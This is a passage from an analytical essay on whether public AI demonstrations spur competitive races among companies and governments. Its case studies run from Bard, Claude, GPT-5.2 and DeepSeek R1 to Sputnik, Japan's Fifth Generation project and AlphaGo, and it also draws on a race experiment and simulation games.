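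Gennai disputes part of this. She says that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google's ethics review process was also weak before ChatGPT weakened it further. Google had pushed out the ethics group's two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021, and most ethics reviews of products were voluntary.

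Even so, Google's case meets every part of the standard. The company relaxed its rules after the demonstration, slides from the time record the change, and several witnesses connect it to ChatGPT. It is less certain how much the demonstration sped Google up. Goldman (2025) reports that Pichai has since said Google would otherwise have launched its chatbot perhaps a few months later. If he is right, the demonstration brought the launch forward by months, and Google lost part of that gain by launching a product that its own reviewers thought unready.

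Google also learned from ChatGPT that the public would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and forgive the company behind it. This differs from the formal models, in which a team learns how capable its rival is. Google's engineers already knew such a system was possible because they had built a comparable one. Pichai later said that Google had been slower because it had more reputation to lose, and that he saw from ChatGPT that "the window had shifted", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. This complicates Christiano's point that published capabilities mostly inform outsiders, because outsiders' reactions can change what an insider does even if the insider learns nothing about the technology.

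### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic says it once withheld a model to avoid this kind of reaction. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The company also says it tries to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even without publishing how they work.

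Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI systems safely, NDTV reports. After another company released its model, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and released its own. Amodei thought that waiting had "probably" gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by doing so.

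The two accounts are consistent, and the first was written close to the time of the events. But both come from Anthropic, which has an interest in seeming responsible, and the 2023 document does not mention an arms race as the reason. The company may also have had ordinary doubts about whether its chatbot was ready to sell.

If the accounts are accurate, they support the race argument in two ways. A leading developer believed that a demonstration would spur its rivals and was willing to lose money to avoid that. It then gave up its restraint when a competitor went ahead with one. The 2023 document describes the condition for releasing Claude as how far the public state of the art had advanced, rather than the result of a safety test. A company with that policy can delay a demonstration only until the next developer catches up.

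The case also suggests a limit to how much any single demonstration can matter. Amodei said a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were. If several developers are within months of the same result, one company's choice to announce it or stay silent changes the date of the first public demonstration by only months.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google and OpenAI had switched positions. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat competing models on several important tests. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

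The release dates suggest that OpenAI hurried GPT-5.2. 9to5Mac notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, which is 97 days apart. GPT-5.2 followed only 29 days after GPT-5.1. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* repeats a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and brought it forward because of competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

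Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Executives added that some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo also denies that the company rushed the release and says the new model is safer than earlier ones.

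Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could not have built the model in ten days but could have brought the launch forward. If the original date was later in December, it gained at most 20 days. The eight-week emergency programme for ChatGPT described by Fortune (2025) is probably a better measure of the response than the launch of one model. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told the magazine that Altman treats a new competitor like a pandemic, to be fought before it gains ground.

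None of these reports shows that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted a better model, which would not necessarily have been a safer one. The customers who tried GPT-5.2 early were checking how well it performed at their work. Simo's assurance about safety is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not shorten its tests, because it rests on the company's own testing and OpenAI faced several lawsuits over ChatGPT at the time.

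The memo also gives reason to doubt that the company was racing toward AGI. *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, by Keegan, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora, and to concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore responded to a rival's success by moving effort, at least for a while, from more general and more autonomous systems to a product that earned money. The pause need not slow AGI in the long run, since revenue from ChatGPT pays for research. But commercial competition can speed up a company's work on its products without bringing AGI any sooner.

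### The paired mathematics results of 2026

Twice in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published solutions to the same famous problem a short time apart. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month.

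On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP and VNP are different, a problem open since the late 1970s. This time Anthropic came first, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix grows faster than polynomially with the matrix's size.

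The companies probably worked on each pair of results in parallel, even though the pairs look like moves in a race. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. If the date is right, the discovery cannot have been a response to that release. If the second company in November was responding to the first, it would have had to find a proof, write it up and prepare a version for the proof checker Lean within a day. Current systems may be able to do that, but the company more likely had a finished proof already.

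A result that comes soon after a rival's may still depend on it, though. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's. Once people know that a conjecture is false, and roughly how to show it, they can quickly find their own proof. Without Anthropic's date for its discovery, an outsider could not tell whether the company had found the algorithm independently or only after seeing OpenAI's result.

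Companies choose when to publish their results. A company that has held a result for ten days may release it as soon as a rival publishes, because being second is worth less the longer it waits. That response would be harmless, since it speeds up the announcement but not the research. Only internal records of when each company decided to publish could show whether this happened.

An earlier demonstration may have influenced both companies. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That might have persuaded Anthropic to aim its models at famous problems too. But the two companies could also have chosen the same problems because those were the best known and their models became able to solve them at about the same time. The proofs don't show whether racing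 reduces safety, because neither company is known to have skipped a precaution to obtain them.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In the cases so far, companies made decisions under pressure. Some companies have also included provisions about their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies in advance.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and protects dangerous models. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

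This last condition matters because in the 2013 race model, the runner-up threatens to overtake the leader by being less careful. A company that kept to the clause could lower its safeguards toward a reckless rival's level but never below it. The least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower theirs. The clause also depends on the rival's safeguards, which are much harder for an outsider to see than its capabilities, so a company could invoke it because it mistakenly believed the rival had been careless.

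In 2026 Anthropic made its policy on pausing development more dependent on what its rivals do. In a March 2023 document, it had said that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied whatever its rivals did. Critics cited this decision in a public statement (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic is now freer to continue development on the ground that others would continue anyway.

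The change fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where no firm can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, was less charitable, saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also objected, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms.

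Anthropic relaxed a written safety commitment while competition was growing, but no particular event at a rival explains the timing. Steady pressure from many competitors could have produced the same decision, so the change is at best suggestive evidence about the effect of demonstrations.

Many people inside the companies describe that pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the same week, said both companies were racing and neither was acting responsibly. Alex Bores, a sceptical politician also quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had worked against state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Companies that say they cannot slow down alone may be right, but they also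 benefit when people believe them.

Outside experts take the danger of a race seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over three rounds, sharing the specialists' reasoning with the group between rounds. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Assuming no new precautions, the specialists put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%, with a catastrophe meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical precautions, they put five risks above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These numbers are averages of opinions that may not be independent, since many of the specialists had presumably heard the same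 stories about Google and OpenAI.

### An experiment with a simplified race

Company cases cannot show what would have happened without the rival, but an experiment can if it changes one thing at a time. The earlier finding about trailing players came from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They paired people online and had each person play a company developing a technology.

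In every round, each of the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 5% chance of losing everything in the 10% group and a 45% chance in the 90% group.

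Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that each person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was almost identical at 60% and 90% (t = −0.01, p = 1 after correction), and taste for risk had no significant effect (coefficient −0.045, p = 0.15). The researchers later added a 10% group, which did differ from the other two (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02).

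The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The table shows their two fullest regressions, one of which also controls for what each player did in the first round.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, if both players had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
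| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

A coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This is the study's strongest result, but the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

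The finding about falling behind is more fragile. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients sum to +0.17 per step ahead, so these players were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when they were ahead. A simpler regression that ignores these combinations also gives a small positive coefficient for being ahead. The pressure to catch up therefore appears mainly among players who had been choosing Safe.

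The experiment gives no evidence on whether seeing a rival's progress makes people less careful. Participants in all three groups saw the other player's last move, earnings, risk and position, and Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. To test the effect of a demonstration, they would have needed to show progress to randomly chosen pairs and hide it from the rest. They also warn that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so the associations between those choices and the previous round may not be causal.

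The game differs from the race argument in two other ways. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the race argument is about disasters that hit everyone. Also, a player who saw a rival jump 1.5 steps knew that the rival had been unsafe, because only an unsafe choice could produce that move, but competitors who see a company demonstrate a powerful model cannot tell whether the advance came from carelessness or a better idea.

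### Faster progress and its causes

If demonstrations make companies race, AI progress might also speed up over time, and it has. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At the old rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then.

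Racing is only one possible cause of the shorter doubling time. Companies have also spent far more on computing power, researchers have found better ways to train models, and AI has begun to speed up its own development. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios. Each of these could shorten the doubling time even without a rival, although rivalry probably explains some of the spending.

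The timing of an acceleration is little help in determining whether a rival's demonstration caused it, because major developers now release models so frequently that any acceleration will begin soon after somebody's demonstration. The best-known demonstrations were also commercial successes, so they attracted customers and investment as well as alarming competitors.

The trend in public models can make research look faster than it is. Suppose that companies used to hold a finished model for six months before release, and that competition cuts this to two. Public models would appear four months earlier, and the time horizon would seem to grow faster during the change, even if research continued at the same rate. Google's release of Bard was partly such a speed-up, since the company already had LaMDA. Once the delay settled at two months, the extra growth would stop. A lasting fall in the time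 horizon's doubling time needs another explanation, such as more money, better methods or AI that helps to build its successors.

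## How governments respond to a demonstration

Governments often respond to a rival's demonstration within weeks, with money, a new institution or a change in the rules. In the best-known cases, however, someone in government already wanted the measure, and the demonstration won them the support to get it. It is therefore easier to show that demonstrations affect the timing of government action than its content. A government that increases its research budget is also not necessarily racing, because it can spend more without accepting more risk.

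### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957 and a month later launched a second satellite, which weighed about half a tonne. Its weight alarmed American officials because a rocket that can lift half a tonne into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent.

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had reorganised much of its research. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later paid for much of the early American work on AI. In July President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, and in September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly $1 billion over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

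Parts of this response predated Sputnik. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915. The education act's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal money for schools and students for years, but opponents feared federal control of education. After Sputnik, the sponsors put the word "defense" in the title and got their bill passed. Historians of the act generally see Sputnik more as the opportunity to pass it than as the source of the idea.

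People also give Sputnik too much credit for the Apollo programme. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, three and a half years after Sputnik and six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*, an opinion article in The Hill, repeats the common view that the satellite catalysed the programme.

The missile build-up of the same years is a better example of racing. Sputnik made Soviet claims about missiles believable, and a month after the launch a committee advising Eisenhower recommended a large increase in American missile production. Photographs from U-2 spy planes led Eisenhower to doubt that the Soviet Union was so far ahead, but he could not explain this in public without revealing the flights. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. A 1961 count showed that the United States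 was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

The satellite was real, but many Americans drew the wrong conclusion from it. The missile build-up continued even after officials knew the conclusion was wrong, and by then the missiles had contractors, budgets and military plans.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have also responded to a rival's plan before the rival had demonstrated anything. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and described a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would draw many logical inferences at once and understand speech and ordinary language. Work began in 1982. Japanese companies had recently taken large shares of the world markets for cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, and foreign officials took the plan seriously.

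Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo meeting and then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The resulting Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million for five years, of which the government paid £200 million. It revived British AI research, which had lost much of its funding in the 1970s after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Researchers now applied for AI funding under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

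In the United States, about a dozen computer and chip companies formed a joint research company. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The programme aimed to build a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting such a programme, and the Japanese plan helped them persuade Congress to support it.

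The Japanese project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers that few customers wanted, because cheaper general-purpose chips had overtaken them. DARPA had already cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s, when results fell short of its promises. The rivalry faded without any agreement between governments because the technology disappointed both sides. Goertzel and Pitt considered a similar ending for an AGI Sputnik moment that proved illusory.

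### AlphaGo in South Korea and China

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest one trillion won in AI by 2020. She said Koreans were "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught them the importance of AI before it was too late (Gizmodo).

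South Korea planned to spend about $840 million, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Private companies would set up a research centre near Seoul, and the government would then pay for its core projects. Park also announced a council of 20 civil servants and industry experts to make public research spending more productive.

A five-year research budget takes more than two days to design, and Gizmodo reported that the research centre was already being prepared before the match. South Korean officials also had an older reason to spend. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* cites a government institute's estimate that the country was 2.6 years behind the leaders in AI. AlphaGo probably made the programme larger, or at least easier to announce. South Korea's response is a weak example of a race between states, because a company gave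 the demonstration and the country was trying to catch up with the whole field.

The Chinese case matters more and is harder to judge. In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers*.

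The 2016 match is more likely to have influenced the plan than the later one. The later match came only two months before the plan, which is a short time to write a national policy. AI had also appeared in the government's "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, before either match. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, traces the 2017 plan to economic policy, and its account of the plan's origins does not mention AlphaGo. According to Carnegie, China's leaders wanted new sources of growth, and their success with 5G telecommunications had persuaded them that state planning could close a technological gap.

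The plan redirected government venture capital funds toward AI rather than creating a new financial system. Chinese governments at various levels set up an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan can't explain the whole rise because it appeared halfway through 2017.

### ChatGPT and China's AI rules

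China's reaction to ChatGPT is a clearer case of a state relaxing its rules after a foreign demonstration. Before November 2022, many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, and its regulators had spent two years tightening control of technology companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, ChatGPT showed them that China had fallen behind.

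In April 2023 China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and of everything their models produced, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections, companies lobbied, and the final version in July was considerably softer. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. One leading Chinese legal scholar defended the new approach in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

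ChatGPT was only one of the pressures on China to relax its AI rules. China's economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, its youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to it in October 2022. The rules were mostly about political content, so relaxing them barely raised the risk of losing control of a powerful system.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders have repeatedly loosened their rules to encourage growth when they thought the country was behind in technology, and tightened control when they felt strong. If that is right, the race argument applies better to a state whose rival gives a demonstration than to one whose own company does.

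### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok of Stanford University writes that it performs on a par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price.

Most of the public reaction came a week later, when DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. On Monday 27 January, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder explain in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) that investors feared efficient models would need fewer chips. Anyone who sold for that reason was betting that companies would spend less on AI hardware, which one would not expect in a race.

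After the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the phrase in remarks printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He used it again the next day in a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, and said that R1 was jarring but nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first. *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, by Paul Steidler, reports that President Trump called the model a positive development, because it showed that AI could cost less, and also a "wakeup call" for American industry.

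Not everyone in Washington was alarmed. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the United States was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Several who were alarmed cited R1 in support of what they had already done. Schumer said it was exactly why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. According to the consultancy FGS Global (2025), David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 was released, a week before the panic.

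The main American decisions compare with R1 as follows.

| Date | Decision | Relation to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration restricts chip exports to China | More than two years earlier |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to the H800, the chip DeepSeek used | 15 months earlier |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Same day, before the public reaction |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan | Four days before the market fall |
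| Late January 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley proposes separating US and Chinese AI | A direct response, but only a bill |
| April 2025 | Administration requires licences to sell the H20 chip to China | Probably a partial response, reversed in July |
| May 2025 | Administration drops Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports | A loosening |
| July 2025 | White House publishes the action plan | Ordered before the panic |
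| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China | A loosening |

Hawley's bill, the most drastic proposal, would have banned trade in AI technology with China, restricted joint research and stopped Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI companies, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). South China Morning Post's *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts* (2025) describes it as one of several quick proposals in Congress. Governments outside the United States, including those of Australia and Italy, restricted the DeepSeek app over privacy or security. Those restrictions targeted a product and did not speed up the governments' own AI programmes.

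R1 intensified an existing debate over chip exports. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 limits. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that officials understood by December 2022 that such chips defeated the purpose of the controls, but took until October 2023 to close the loophole. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek could therefore have bought the H800 legally, and R1 showed the effect of a loophole that officials had already closed.

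The law firm Mintz (2025) noted in January that R1 added urgency to an action plan already in preparation and made it less certain that the administration would stay out of the industry's way. The plan, published in July, used the language of the space race, but an analyst told the South China Morning Post that in essence little had changed since Biden. The plan's measures included tighter controls on chipmaking tools, which continued an existing policy.

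In China, R1 made leaders more confident. They invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings and encouraged local governments and state-owned companies to use DeepSeek's models. They also tightened control. Provincial officials reportedly screened people who wanted to invest in DeepSeek, and some of its employees handed over their passports. Despite the state's enthusiasm, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50% lower than a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

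On this evidence, R1 changed what American politicians said far more than what the government did in the following year. The policy it is most likely to have caused, the licensing of H20 sales, lasted three months.

### The case that the race is real

Some may think the race was already under way before R1. If two states are already developing AI as fast as they can, a demonstration will not speed either of them up much, and policies will predate it. In 2024 a congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. On this view, Americans learned from R1 how close their rival was, which kept them from slowing down.

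There is good evidence of rivalry on the Chinese side. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a paper from MERICS, a European institute that studies China, finds that Beijing is pursuing independence at every level of AI technology, from chips to language models, for national and economic security. American export controls are one of its main motives. The consultancy Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect, in which American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan, and China's responses prompt harsher controls. This cycle can occur even if neither government wants a race.

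R1 also changed some sceptics' minds. A witness from R Street, an American free-market think tank, told Congress that ten months earlier he had considered the United States lucky not to face a Chinese surprise in AI. He now thought that China had caught up. He followed the field professionally, and his change of belief is the one that the first step of the race argument predicts.

A mistaken belief may be enough to produce a dangerous response. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation essay collection. Even if AI could never disable a nuclear arsenal, a leader who feared that a rival was about to do so might attack first. A staged or exaggerated demonstration could therefore do as much harm as a real one.

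Two other contributors disagree about whether haste is the danger. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads developers to neglect safety and security, and that the damage will grow as their systems become more powerful. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. If Kreps is right, a clear demonstration could calm governments by replacing guesses with facts. That did not happen with Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union could launch a heavy rocket but left Americans guessing about how many missiles the Soviets had.

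### The case that companies promote the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He has called it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him and agrees that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors developed the argument in a 2026 paper about technology companies and American policy.

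Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to China's 2017 AI plan, so an announcement was again enough to cause alarm. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI, which had both pressed for more spending, won large contracts.

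On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration and R1's release, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The market fell six days later. Wang must have planned the campaign before he could know how Washington would react to R1, so the idea of an AI race was already there for a demonstration to confirm.

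The AI Now Institute calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy on chips.

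The financial motive is well documented, but it does not show that the story is false. An arms manufacturer may exaggerate a real threat. Companies also do not all want the same policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia earns money when the government relaxes them.

Liu and Widder offer an explanation in which the people involved could all be sincere. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. They argue that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. When DeepSeek did well with that chip, American officials took this as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media concluded that the controls had failed and that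 China should rely on itself.

Ordinary users saw less of a contest. People on the American forum Reddit connected the chips with Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. But the study also reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 as having put China ahead of the United States. This is a reason to qualify Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, since Chinese officials do talk about being ahead, even if they say little about superintelligence.

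As far as outsiders can see, Chinese spending goes largely toward adoption. The government's "AI+" campaign encourages factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. Liaoning province, for example, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. R1 sped up the campaign, which had begun in 2024. A country that mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy has less reason to fear finishing second, because it can copy a good model some months later and still get most of the benefit.

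This evidence is mostly about public programmes, such as provincial plans for factories, which would not include a secret effort to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not show the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The surrendered passports at DeepSeek are a small step toward such secrecy.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict alarmed speeches after a Chinese success, so such speeches are not evidence for one over the other. Decisions in which competing with China conflicts with earning money are better evidence. A government that believes the winner of an AI race will dominate the world should block sales of the best chips to its rival, however much money the chipmaker loses. The United States has loosened its chip controls several times. Schumer attacked the sale of the H200 in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s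 Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*, saying it would help China win. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing.

Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less likely to build a rival industry. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a broader change of aim, from keeping American hardware away from rivals to selling American chips and models around the world. This is still competition, but for customers, and it does not reward whoever reaches AGI first in the way the formal models assume.

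Another test of what motivates governments is how they react to reassuring news. If fear of China drives American policy, evidence that China is behind or uninterested should reduce the urgency, whereas if lobbying does, lobbyists will make the same requests with a new justification. American officials read R1, which had needed relatively little computing power, as a reason to build more data centres and power plants. That fits the lobbying account, though officials who sincerely feared China might also reason that efficient methods make every chip more valuable.

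The most direct evidence would come from Chinese budgets. The race argument would gain strong support if China suddenly moved state money from AI adoption to training ever larger models soon after an American demonstration. Continued spending on adoption in factories and hospitals after several such demonstrations would count against it. Researchers would need to know when officials drafted each decision, because announcement dates can mislead, as they did in South Korea.

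Both accounts may also become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the American story. Chinese spending on AGI would then prove that a race existed, but not that the story was accurate when companies first told it.

### Races in simulation games

Researchers have also asked people to play the governments. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research without knowing what the others will do that turn. It may keep its choices secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43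 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

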